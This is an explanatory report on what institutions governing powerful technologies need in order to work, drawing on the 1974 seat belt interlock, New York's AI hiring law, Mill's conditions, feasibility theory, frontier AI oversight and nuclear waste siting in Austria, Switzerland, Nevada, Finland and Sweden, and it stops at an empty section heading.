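# What institutions that govern powerful technologies need in order to work: public acceptance, governing capacity and willingness to comply

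## Three conditions for an institution to work

Most countries leave control of dangerous technologies to permanent bodies such as nuclear inspectorates, medicines agencies, aviation authorities and, in the last few years, offices that oversee artificial intelligence (AI). These are governing institutions, meaning lasting bodies or sets of rules with a mandate to direct how people develop or use a technology. In this report, a technology is powerful if its misuse or failure can harm very many people, including people who never chose to use it.

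An institution that governs a powerful technology can fail even when its rules are sound. The public may reject it, its staff may be unable to do the work, or the companies, users or states it governs may not follow the rules. To exist or to achieve its purpose, the institution therefore needs at least some degree of public acceptance, governing capacity and willingness to comply.

### The seat belt interlock

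In the early 1970s few Americans wore seat belts, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars, turned to the ignition interlock, a device that kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. From August 1973 carmakers could install it as one way to meet the agency's crash-protection standard, as NHTSA recounts in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2013). Most cars of the 1974 model year had one.

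The interlock increased belt use at first. *Buckling Up* (2004), the Transportation Research Board's history and review for the US National Academies, describes an observational study of traffic at 138 sites. In cars with the interlock, 59 percent of drivers wore belts, compared with 28 percent in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light.

Then drivers learned to get round the system. Belt use in the 1974 cars fell from 64 percent in February to 41 percent in November, which NHTSA attributes to mechanical faults as well as tampering. Only 54 percent of the owners its researchers interviewed said they had not defeated the system. Among people who did not wear belts, the group the device was meant for, 87 percent viewed it unfavourably.

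The agency had had some warning. The Transportation Research Board could find only one prior study, which used rental cars. In that study, a third of drivers said they would disconnect a seat belt interlock in their own car, and the interlock did not raise belt use significantly more than a buzzer did. The agency went ahead without adequate field trials.

Congress received many angry letters. The House voted 339 to 49 for an amendment against the interlock, according to Time's 1974 news report *A No to Belts and Bags*. The amendment would also have stopped the government from making air bags mandatory, though few members seem to have noticed. On 27 October 1974, a law barred the agency from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to meet its standard, and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. A later test found that belt use was 13.1 percent with the eight-second reminder and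 12.8 percent without it.

All three conditions failed in this case, but to different degrees. Evasion and faulty equipment weakened the rule without eliminating its benefit. Even at 41 percent, belt use in the interlock cars was higher than in the 1973 models, for which studies' estimates ranged from 3 to 28 percent. Congress ended the rule because the public refused to accept it.

State laws, which police enforced with tickets, were the main reason seat belt use in America rose from the teens in the 1970s to 75 percent in 2002. By 2012 it had reached 86 percent. Most drivers accepted a traffic law requiring them to wear belts, though they had rejected the same requirement when a machine in their own car enforced it. The comparison is loose, because belts had also become more comfortable. The stakes also differ from those of other technologies, since unbelted drivers mainly endanger themselves,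 whereas a company that evades a rule on reactors or AI endangers strangers.

### What a governing institution has to do

Governing a technology involves at least five tasks: setting rules, learning what is happening, deciding how to respond, enforcing the decision, and revising the rules when they do not work. Scholars of regulation divide this work slightly differently. Colin Scott, drawing on earlier writers in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, says that any system of control needs a standard, a way of monitoring, and some action that brings conduct back towards the standard. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) identifies five tasks within enforcement alone: detecting bad conduct, developing tools for responding to it, applying those tools, assessing the results, and modifying the approach.

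The tasks depend on one another, and the one that most often fails unnoticed is finding out what is happening. Baldwin and Black use English sea fisheries as an example. Boats move about and land their catch at many points on the coast, and inspectors can afford to check only a small share of them. The quota system therefore relies on skippers' own reports, which often understate the catch. Because nobody knows how many offences go undetected, nobody can tell whether enforcement works, and the regulator has little evidence to guide changes.

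New York City's law on automated hiring ran into similar trouble. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may use such a tool only if an audit has tested it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

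In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Department staff had reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The law carried penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but these are of little use if the department does not detect violations. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

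### Acceptance, upkeep and performance

The idea that an institution depends on the people around it is much older than any of these agencies. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill stated it in general form in *Considerations on Representative Government* in 1861. He had long administrative experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, he worked at the East India Company for almost 35 years and rose to a senior post managing dispatches for colonial government.

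John Stuart Mill argues that political machinery "does not act of itself". It has to be run "by men, and even by ordinary men", and it needs their active participation as well as their acquiescence. He derives three conditions from this, which this report calls acceptance, upkeep and performance.

Acceptance is a low bar. The people need not want the form of government, so long as they are "not so unwilling as to oppose an insurmountable obstacle" to it. Upkeep asks for both the will and the ability to keep the government standing. A people may prefer free institutions and yet fail to fight for them under attack, or hand them over to a popular leader in a moment of panic. Performance asks for the will and the ability to carry out whatever duties the government places on its people so that it can serve its purpose. Elections do little good where voters sell their votes, and criminal law does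 little where witnesses would sooner shelter an offender than testify. (Some of his other illustrations are colonial prejudice.)

Mill adds that the word "do" covers "forbearances as well as acts". His example is that people must refrain from private revenge and let the courts deal with wrongs against them. Much technology regulation also requires forbearance, such as not selling a component, not running an experiment, or not releasing a product before a regulator has seen it. The interlock required drivers to buckle up and to leave the device alone, and many of them tampered with it. Forbearance is also harder to check than action. An inspector can witness an act at one place and time, but must be able to look everywhere to confirm that a company isn't doing something forbidden.

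The conditions differ in strictness. Mill concludes that no government can last without acceptance and upkeep, but that performance need hold only "in some considerable measure". A few pages earlier, he writes that the failure of any of the three makes a form of government unsuitable. The passages are consistent if a complete failure of performance makes a government unsuitable and a partial failure only makes it work less well. Mill does allow for such degrees, since he accepts that a government may work badly and still be better than any other available. His claim is also about what can exist permanently, so it is compatible with the interlock rule having survived for some fourteen months without public acceptance.

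He thinks advocacy is useful, because a people that has learned to want an institution is partly prepared to run it. The Italian patriots of his day, he thought, had no other way to prepare their country for free and united government. But he closes by warning reformers to consider the abilities needed to run an institution, and to avoid stirring up "a desire too much in advance of the capacity". New York's hiring law fits the warning fairly well. The city passed it before anyone else in the world had such a law, and two years into enforcement, most test calls to its complaint line were still getting lost.

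### Who has to meet which condition

Mill describes a single people that accepts its government, maintains it and obeys it. In technology regulation, different groups have these roles. The public and its representatives accept or block the institution, officials run it, and companies comply or don't. An international institution also governs states. The officials' work is itself usually divided. Scott observes that in most rich countries legislatures write the rules, departments and agencies monitor compliance, and courts impose sanctions, while the United States is unusual in how often it gives all three tasks to a single agency.

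Governing capacity is an institution's ability to carry out its mandate with the authority, information, skills, money, independence and time it has. It covers only part of what upkeep meant in 1861, because it leaves out the courage of citizens who defend their institutions. It is also broader in one respect, because it includes whether an institution works, and an institution can be secure and still not work. New York's consumer department, which nobody was trying to abolish, is an example.

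An institution's performance depends on ability, as does its upkeep. A driver who had buckled up might still find that the car would not start because its seat-belt interlock was faulty. The remedy depends on whether ability or willingness is missing. A fine may persuade an unwilling company to comply, but it does not help one that cannot do what the rule demands.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) groups the conditions for governing digital technology under two headings, ability and legitimacy, where the older scheme has three. Legitimacy is the right to rule, or the belief among the governed that a body has that right. The paper argues that states can build the abilities they lack, some with more difficulty than others, whereas technical skill cannot give a platform company a democratic mandate. That is a good reason to prefer states as governors, but it leaves open whether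 the governed will cooperate, which should be a separate condition for AI. In *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for the most advanced AI, the state's legislators conceded that collective safety would depend partly on the care that developers take.

These are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. A model is a program that acquires its abilities from data through a long computation called training. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so California used computing power as a stand-in. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later modifications as well as the original training run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a company legally becomes a frontier developer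 as soon as it starts to train such a model. The legislators accepted that models from smaller companies might one day be dangerous too and need a further law.

Testing, or evaluating, a model means setting it tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Failing a task is weaker evidence than passing it, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. In the United States, a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI does this testing. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was later renamed CAISI, before taking its current name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary. In May 2026, while still called CAISI, it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind,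 Microsoft and xAI before release. In the European Union, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these jurisdictions, too, had built the capacity to evaluate AI without the legal authority to act on the results. It counted 144 bodies with some part in governing general-purpose AI. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators, and four in five bodies were older than their AI mandate. The study describes the focus on particular uses of AI, such as government procurement or finance, as a design choice rather than a shortfall.

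| Condition | Who must meet it | In the interlock case | For advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public acceptance | Citizens and the legislators who answer to them | Drivers who wrote to Congress; the House and Senate | Voters and legislators who can pass, weaken or repeal an AI law |
| Governing capacity | Officials, and whoever gives them powers and money | The road safety agency | CAISSI, the AI Office and the many older bodies with an AI mandate |
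| Willingness to comply | Companies and users; states, where the rules are international | Carmakers, who had to meet the standard; drivers, who had to buckle up and leave the device alone | Frontier developers, the businesses and people who use their models, and states that sign agreements |

States play a part in all three conditions. Their legislatures can block an institution, their budgets pay for its staff, and under a treaty they must comply themselves. Those who are governed can also respond differently to the same rule. In 1974, carmakers fitted the interlocks, but their customers disconnected them. Likewise, an AI developer can build in all the safeguards a rule requires while its users look for ways to remove them.

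## Do such conditions limit which institutions we can choose?

If an institution needs public acceptance, governing capacity and willingness to comply, the lack of any one of them looks like a reason to reject it. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An institution is worth creating only if it can serve its purpose.
2. It can serve its purpose only if all three conditions hold.
3. In this case, one of them does not hold.
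4. So we should choose another institution.

Steps 1 to 3 imply that the institution is not worth creating, but step 4 needs the further assumption that some other institution would do better. The earlier steps are also too strong, and the weaker versions that are defensible rule out far fewer institutions.

### Partial success

It makes sense to choose an institution if it would do more good than the alternatives, including doing nothing, even if it would not fully achieve its purpose. Hardly any institution does, so requiring complete success would have ruled out most of the regulation that now exists. It would also have ruled out the seat belt interlock, which still did some good after months of tampering.

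Partial success can still be worse than nothing. In *Utopophobia*, the philosopher Estlund (2014) gives the example of schemes that compensate victims of injustice. A society of very impartial people might do best without these schemes, because they encourage selfish thinking, but abolishing them among people as they are could be a disaster. A half-working regulator can also do harm if people rely on its approval. Families living near a reactor may be worse off if an inspectorate certifies it without a proper examination than if they knew that nobody was checking it.

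### Necessary conditions and substitutes

Step 2 is nearly true by definition, since an institution with no governing capacity cannot carry out its mandate. Naming specific requirements, such as a large staff or a long tradition of obeying the law, makes the claim informative but also more likely to be wrong.

Mill answered a similar claim from writers of his day, who held that institutions must grow out of a nation's history and customs. He replied that history and customs were "mere aids and facilities". People accept and run a familiar institution more easily, and a sensible legislator takes advantage of that, but people also learn to do things that are new to them.

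The best-known case against lists of prerequisites comes from economic history. Britain industrialised first, and it had capital, wage labour and enterprising businessmen. Fishlow (2003), in *Review of Gerschenkron 1962*, says the central idea of Gerschenkron (1962), *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, was that backward economies systematically found substitutes for such supposed prerequisites. Where capital or entrepreneurs were missing, for example, the state raised the investment funds, and industry relied on large plants with a lot of machinery, according to St John (2024), in *Economic Backwardness*. Gerschenkron still accepted that later countries had broadly followed the same path, as Germany did after England.

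Mill gives a political example of this. In the ancient world, popular government could not extend beyond a single city, because citizens had to meet in one place to form a public opinion. Elected representatives and newspapers later made it unnecessary to meet in one place.

Substitutes also have requirements. New York's hiring law relied on published audits, so the city did not have to test every hiring tool itself. But city staff still had to read the audits properly, and they missed most of the problems. Gerschenkron's substitutes also depended on a state that could raise and direct money, and a country with a weak regulator may not have such a state.

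The economist Albert Hirschman went further than Gerschenkron in *Obstacles to Development* (1965). He argued that some supposed obstacles turn into assets, while others never need removing or can wait until development is under way. For instance, the extended family was thought to discourage effort because relatives share whatever anyone earns, but it can also provide a new business with capital and trusted managers. Hirschman's argument is a good reason to distrust confident lists of obstacles. It is less reassuring for those who govern dangerous technologies, because misjudging an obstacle to reactor safety may cause an accident rather than the lost income that follows from misjudging an obstacle to growth.

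The three conditions also differ in how much a small shortfall matters. Acceptance has something like a threshold, since a bill either passes or fails, and one vote in Congress can end a rule. Partial compliance with a seat belt rule still helps, because each driver who buckles up is safer whatever the others do. But where a single violation could kill thousands of people, a rule may achieve little unless nearly every company obeys it.

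### Measuring feasibility

Whether a condition holds is often uncertain, and it depends on what people do. Philosophers discuss this as a question of feasibility. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith define a feasible state of affairs, roughly, as one we could actually bring about. They propose one test that rules options out and another that ranks them.

In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) states both tests as probabilities. An outcome passes the first test if some agent can take an action that gives it a probability above zero. Only hard constraints, such as the laws of nature or the absolute limit of a budget, make an outcome fail. The second test measures how feasible the outcome is by its probability given the best available action. Soft constraints, which include economic, institutional and cultural circumstances, lower this probability without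 reducing it to zero. Public hostility, too few staff and reluctant companies are mostly soft constraints, so they seldom rule an institution out. A very good outcome may be worth pursuing even when it is not very feasible.

Lawford-Smith assumes that the agent tries to bring about the outcome, so the agent's own motivation does not affect the probability of success. Other people's motivation does affect it, because it is part of the agent's circumstances. The same outcome can therefore be more feasible for one agent than for another.

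Suppose a legislature is considering a licensing law for a dangerous technology. If it passes the law, there is a 50 percent chance that companies will cooperate. Licensing achieves its purpose 80 percent of the time with their cooperation and 20 percent of the time without it. For the legislature, the feasibility of successful licensing is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5. (The numbers are invented.)

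| Who acts | Best action | Chance that licensing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature | Pass the law | 50 percent |
| The companies, acting together once the law is in force | Cooperate | 80 percent |
| Campaigners | Run a campaign that raises the chance of the law passing from 10 to 20 percent | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent |

A forecaster who expects no campaign would put the chance of success at only 5 percent, because the legislature will probably not pass the law. A legislator who cites that 5 percent as proof that licensing is infeasible is counting the legislature's own reluctance as an obstacle.

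Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that people do count an agent's own reluctance as a constraint on what is feasible. His example is a former Indian civil servant who said it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases. The statement makes sense only if the government's unwillingness to sacrifice growth counts as a constraint. Wiens also thinks that people can increase money, institutional capacity and motivation, but only up to hard limits.

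His most useful point about the three conditions is that they have to hold at the same time. Suppose a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A country might be able to obtain each of these separately but not all of them, because what it uses for one is no longer available for another. American seat belt policy ran into a similar difficulty, since the public rejected the interlock that worked and the short reminder that Congress tolerated had almost no effect.

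Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that nobody checks whether they could cook all their favourite dishes at once before deciding whether they can bake a chocolate cake. This is a fair answer where several goals compete for the same resources, but it does not help where a single goal needs several ingredients, as a cake does. Silva argues more persuasively that resources belong to particular agents. American health reform may be beyond a group of volunteers with day jobs but well within the power of Congress and the president.

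Southwood's *The feasibility issue* raises two further problems for the conditional account. First, suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps had a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he could not even try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. The rescue would still be feasible on this account, because he would succeed if he tried, and that seems wrong to many people. Second, the account needs an agent, and institutions do not always have one. Democracy might emerge gradually in Equatorial Guinea even though no person or organisation was able to bring it about. Even if every member of a group can do their part, they may be unable to work together.

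These objections are serious for the account as a definition. They matter less for its practical use, which is to make people say who would act, what they would do and how likely it is to work. Such detail is important because calling a proposal "infeasible" tends to end discussion. Southwood argues in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* that the concept's main function is to settle which options are worth deliberating about at all. Yet he warns in his earlier survey that such judgements are unreliable. People call a thing infeasible when they mean that it is unlikely or wrong. They also reject a proposal because one version of it would fail, as when someone dismisses a carbon-neutral economy because it could not be achieved without higher petrol prices.

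### When a company or a state refuses

Unwillingness is easy to confuse with inability. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, holds that a person is able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to bring himself to dispose of it properly. Bill would succeed if he tried, so he is able to dispose of it properly and still ought to. He would have no excuse even if everyone else were just as selfish.

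Estlund still thinks reformers must take selfishness into account, and he calls institutional proposals "worthless" if they ignore how people will actually behave. A society may have a duty to build an institution and comply with it, yet be wrong to build it if people will not comply. Similarly, a surgeon ought to make an incision and sew it up, but ought not to make it if nobody will sew it up.

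A company's refusal to follow a rule therefore does not limit what the company ought to do. For the legislature, the refusal is a forecast of how the company will behave, and the legislature can change that behavior. Estlund notes that what people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and incentives they face, though some threats would be too oppressive to use. A company that refuses a request may obey a law with heavy fines. It may also announce a refusal as a bargaining move. If legislators treat every announced refusal as a fixed limit, companies will learn to announce more refusals.

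A state's refusal to join a treaty is harder to change, because other governments have fewer ways to pressure it. Lawford-Smith points out that Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans emigrate, but Australia cannot take them in unless he does. For Australia, his refusal is close to a fixed fact. The difficulty grows with the number of parties. Estlund observes in *Utopophobia* that everyone could refrain from nepotism, but nobody could get everyone to refrain.

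Some refusals come from fear of acting alone. Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, imagines a dictatorship that would fall if two percent of the population protested. Maggie, who is typical of the most committed opponents, repeatedly resolves to confide in her husband or a friend, but fear of informers stops her each time. Wiens argues that a person who keeps making sincere efforts and failing really is unable to act, and that the same can be true of a whole society. Estlund (2015) replies that he meant to refute a general rule, for which a few counterexamples like Bill are enough. Both can be right, because Bill, unlike Maggie, makes no sincere effort. A company that would adopt a costly safeguard if its rivals did is less constrained than Maggie, but it too may need assurance about its rivals more than it needs punishment.

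### Changing the conditions

People can sometimes create a missing condition. In Lawford-Smith's example, someone who speaks no Portuguese today can enrol in a class. Similarly, a regulator without engineers can train some. Advocacy also helps prepare a people for an institution, Mill argues, since "much dwelling on an idea will make it familiar". Whether a condition counts as fixed depends on the deadline. A regulator that needs engineers next spring cannot get them from a ten-year training programme. Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate what is feasible with confidence beyond the medium term, which is a reason for caution about both dismissing and promising ambitious institutions.

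Mill's use of his conditions shows how badly such judgements can go. The objection is that the conditions gave rulers a respectable way to declare their subjects unfit for freedom and stay in power. Mill wrote that a "rude people" too violent to leave revenge to the courts needs a government that is "in a considerable degree despotic" and that the people do not control. He named Hindus as a people who would lie under oath to protect a thief. He worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

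The objection succeeds against sweeping judgements about whole peoples. Mill's own text counts against them too, because he says that no one can decide what a people is capable of by "any sweeping rule", and that when people distrust the law, bad government has usually taught them to. The objection also shows that his bar for acceptance is too low, because a conqueror with enough soldiers can overcome most opposition without thereby gaining the right to rule.

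It is still reasonable to make the narrower claim that a particular institution may fail in a particular place, and evidence about how people and officials there behave can show this. Such evidence gives nobody else a right to govern, and any alternative has to pass the same test. It also matters who makes the judgement, because some people benefit from it. The East India Company gained from the belief that Indians could not govern themselves, just as a company today gains from the belief that its regulator is too ignorant to oversee it. The belief about the regulator may be true, but it needs support from someone with less to gain.

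### Whether the strongest decide anyway

A broader objection is that we have little choice of institutions, because whoever holds the most power in society will control the government. A new institution can then last only if power has already shifted. This objection has some force wherever regulated companies have more money and expertise than the regulator.

Mill accepts part of this argument but thinks it misdescribes power. Numbers, property and intelligence all contribute to power, yet a weaker group can dominate a stronger one if it is better organised, and holding office makes organising much easier. Opinion also affects whether and how people use their power. He writes that one person with a belief has as much power as ninety-nine who have only interests. His main examples are the end of slavery in the British Empire and of serfdom in Russia, which he credits to the spread of moral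 convictions and more enlightened opinion.

The slavery case is less clear than he makes it, since Parliament also paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation. Conviction may have made abolition possible while the payment reduced resistance to it. The example still counts against the idea that the existing balance of power determines everything in advance. Public opinion can also end a rule, as it did with the interlock.

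## Public acceptance: what it is and how much is needed

Public acceptance is the public's willingness to let a government set up an institution and to let that institution operate. Mill saw that acceptance can be much weaker than support. Most people could not name the body that inspects their country's nuclear reactors, but they accept it in this sense because they let it operate.

### Acceptance, trust and legitimacy

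Trust is the belief that an institution is honest and good at its job. It makes acceptance easier, but people can accept a regulator they distrust because they would rather have a poor one than none.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes normative legitimacy, which is the right to rule, from sociological legitimacy, which is the widespread belief that an institution has that right. Acceptance can exist without either, since people also put up with institutions out of indifference or because resistance looks hopeless.

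Belief in an institution's right to rule is still worth having, because it gives people what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to go along with a decision, meaning one that holds whatever they think of the decision. A resident who believes parliament is entitled to choose a site for nuclear waste has some reason not to obstruct the choice, even if she thinks it a bad one. If people accept an institution only because they have liked its decisions so far, they may stop accepting it after the first decision they dislike.

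Buchanan and Keohane add that people have to accept the particular institution on offer, not just agree that some institution is needed. Swiss opinion on nuclear waste shows the difference. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports on a national survey for Nagra, the company responsible for disposing of the waste. In that survey, 86 percent of people wanted a solution as soon as possible, but almost a quarter took no interest in the discussion as long as nobody built the repository near them.

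Only 37 percent of the same respondents saw a solution to the waste problem as a reason to build new nuclear plants. Accepting how a country governs a technology is therefore different from accepting the technology itself. An opponent of nuclear power may want the strictest possible inspectorate, and the American drivers who rejected the seat belt interlock still accepted cars.

Most well-documented disputes are about a facility or a line of research and only indirectly about a regulator. They are still evidence about institutions, because an agency required to bury nuclear waste fails if no community will accept it.

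### Participation and results

*Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) describes two reasons people in modern democracies believe a government has the right to decide for them. Input legitimacy comes from participation, usually through elections, which makes decisions respond to what people want. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the problems people share. Independent regulators and central banks rely mostly on output legitimacy because voters cannot remove the people who run them. But if these institutions stay in conflict with the majority, a legislature can use ordinary law to reverse their decisions or end their independence.

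In Scharpf's view, the more people may lose from a policy, the more legitimacy it needs. A policy that threatens life, liberty, property or deep moral convictions needs a stronger justification than one that leaves most people slightly better off. This would explain why hardly anyone questioned the European Community's legitimacy for decades. Its rules on trade and product standards were fairly uncontroversial, and people began to question its legitimacy after it moved into security, employment and social policy.

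Governing powerful technologies is among the tasks that require the most public acceptance. A new institution also has no results to show, and its later results will largely be accidents that did not happen. Scharpf argues that good results cannot fully make up for weak participation, or the reverse. If he is right, an agency with an excellent safety record can still lose a fight over a decision if it consulted nobody about it.

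### A bare majority in Austria

Austria finished building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf before asking voters whether to switch it on. Protests grew from the mid-1970s. The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, favoured the plant but could not win over enough opposition members of parliament, so he turned to a referendum. According to *Before the referendum*, a history on the plant's website, he expected voters to approve the plant.

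On 5 November 1978, 50.47 percent of Austrian voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant, on a turnout of 64 percent. The margin was some 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million, according to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, by the Austrian history museum hdgö. Chancellor Kreisky had hinted during the campaign that he might resign if he lost. The conservative People's Party, which had abruptly turned against nuclear power, then campaigned harder. The margin was so small that people who cared more about removing Kreisky than about the reactor may have decided the result.

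The result was still binding in practice. In December 1978 a new law barred further steps towards nuclear plants without first consulting the citizens, as Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* recounts. The owners kept the plant and its 200 employees ready until 1985, and Kreisky and his successors looked for a way to start it. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended those efforts. A narrow majority had been enough to stop a finished reactor permanently.

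### The host town and its neighbours

A national vote counts everyone's opinion equally, although the people who live near a facility bear most of the risk. Switzerland faced this problem at Wellenberg, a mountain in the small canton of Nidwalden where Nagra wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste. According to *Technical safety vs. public involvement* (2010), the cantonal government invited Nagra to explore the site in 1985 without consulting its parliament or the public. Opponents campaigned for a cantonal right of veto and won it.

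Residents of the host town, Wolfenschiessen, had voted 63 percent in favour of hosting the company that would run the repository and 70 percent in favour of the necessary zoning, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*. But on 25 June 1995 the canton rejected the project, with 52.5 percent against. Wolfenschiessen voted 55.3 percent in favour, while more than 60 percent of voters in the neighbouring villages voted no.

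Money explains part of the split. Under a 1994 agreement, the town was to receive 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for forty years, and the canton's electricity company was to receive free power worth about the same, according to Année politique suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*. Residents of Dallenwil, the neighbouring village, expected construction traffic and noise, but Nagra offered the village no compensation and gave it little attention. In a later survey, Dallenwil's residents stood out for believing that the process had treated them unfairly.

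Offering money can also reduce acceptance. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen whether they would accept the repository, and 50.8 percent said yes. When the interviewers added that parliament would pay each resident a yearly sum, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent, and raising the sum changed almost nobody's mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had displaced a sense of civic duty. Yet the following year the town approved an agreement that paid it millions. People may see the survey's hypothetical offer of cash to individuals as a bribe, but consider money that the town negotiated for its common budget fair compensation.

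After the defeat in 1995, Nagra and the cantonal government met many of the objections. They made the waste retrievable, reduced the application to an exploratory tunnel, appointed a panel of experts with differing views, and extended compensation to every municipality in the canton. The canton rejected the project again in 2002, with 57.5 percent voting no, and 62.9 percent voted no in Dallenwil. Using a 2007 survey that fewer than a third of the households answered, *Technical safety vs. public involvement* found that only 6 percent of those who had voted no in 1995 switched to yes, and 3 percent switched the other way. Those figures imply a small gain for the project, but support fell, so either people misremembered their votes or new voters made the difference. Many residents took the second vote as an affront because they had already given their answer.

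Nagra's president complained that a canton with 28,000 eligible voters could decide the matter for the whole country, Swissinfo reported after the vote. He had a point, because everyone in Switzerland who uses nuclear electricity contributes to the waste, and if every canton can refuse it, the waste stays where it is. But the same argument also counts against the canton's own majority, which overruled the one town that would have lived above the repository and was willing to. The vote also excluded Engelberg, a resort next to the host town, because it lies in another canton.

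The Swiss parliament later removed the obstacle by abolishing the cantonal veto, but local opposition remained. When Nidwalden voted again on a repository at Wellenberg in February 2011, 80 percent were against it, according to Ballotpedia's *Nidwalden, Switzerland, Nuclear Waste Repository Question (2011)*.

### Nevada and Finland

The United States tried to site a permanent nuclear waste repository without local consent. In 1987 Congress restricted the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Federal law allowed the state to object and Congress to overrule it. Nevada's governor formally objected on 8 April 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The House approved the site a month later by 306 votes to 117 (Congressional Research Service, 2002), and the Senate followed in July.

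Nevada continued to oppose the repository, citing dangers such as water seepage, earthquakes and volcanoes. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in June 2008. The Obama administration then halted the project, citing the state's continued opposition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*. A repository takes decades to plan and build, and a single president or Congress that sides with its opponents can stop it. *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) reports that the site is unfinished and abandoned nearly forty years after Congress chose it. More than 95,000 metric tons of waste have piled up around the country.

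Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave municipalities an unconditional veto. In 1993 the council of Eurajoki, a town that already had two reactors on the island of Olkiluoto, voted to keep its ban on nuclear waste disposal, but it lifted the ban a year later. *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo, 2008) traces the change to several causes. The Finnish parliament had just prohibited both the export and the import of nuclear waste, so the country had to bury its own waste but would not have to take any from abroad. Councillors also heard that the repository might be built a few hundred metres away in a neighbouring municipality, which would then collect the tax.

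Tax mattered a great deal in Eurajoki, where the reactors' owner, TVO, supplied a third of the town's tax revenue in the late 1980s. From 1998, councillors, TVO and the waste company Posiva met in a working party to negotiate terms. Posiva leased an old mansion from the town and lent it 6.9 million euros to build a new home for the elderly. In January 2000 the council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7. Parliament ratified the decision on 18 May 2001 (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2020). The vote was 159 to 3, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site*.

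In October 2026 Posiva received the world's first operating licence for a spent nuclear fuel repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva cannot begin operations until the safety regulator has carried out a final inspection.

Finland's success came from narrower consent than its reputation suggests. Councillors voted on behalf of residents, and researchers could read the minutes of the compensation talks only after a court ruling in 2006. Eurajoki also depends on one company for a third of its tax revenue, so it is not in a strong position to refuse that company. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, 2021) calls Eurajoki a "bystander partnership", because the town left safety to the authorities and concentrated on its own economy.

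Sweden involved its towns more deeply. Protests forced the Swedish waste company, SKB, to stop test drilling in 1985, and in 1992 it wrote to every Swedish municipality to ask for volunteers. Only a few remote ones showed interest, so SKB turned to towns that already had nuclear facilities. One of these, Östhammar, built up its own organisation to scrutinise SKB's plans and sometimes changed them. Its council approved the repository in October 2020. Kari and colleagues present the two countries as contrasting models, but both obtained a site. Close involvement was apparently not essential, though both towns had a veto and already knew the nuclear industry.

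American policy has since moved towards consent. A federal commission recommended it in 2012, and the strategy that followed expected a permanent site to be chosen by 2026, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*. That has not happened, but in July 2026 the Department of Energy named five states as possible hosts for campuses that would combine waste management with new nuclear projects. Portuondo (2026), in *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home*, found that this pairing was weakening political resistance. Patel (2026), in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*, reports that on 3 December the department chose those three states to begin drafting host agreements. A draft agreement is not binding, and Nevada's experience suggests that a state government's current interest is a poor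 guide to whether its successors will agree.

### Genes, embryos and crops

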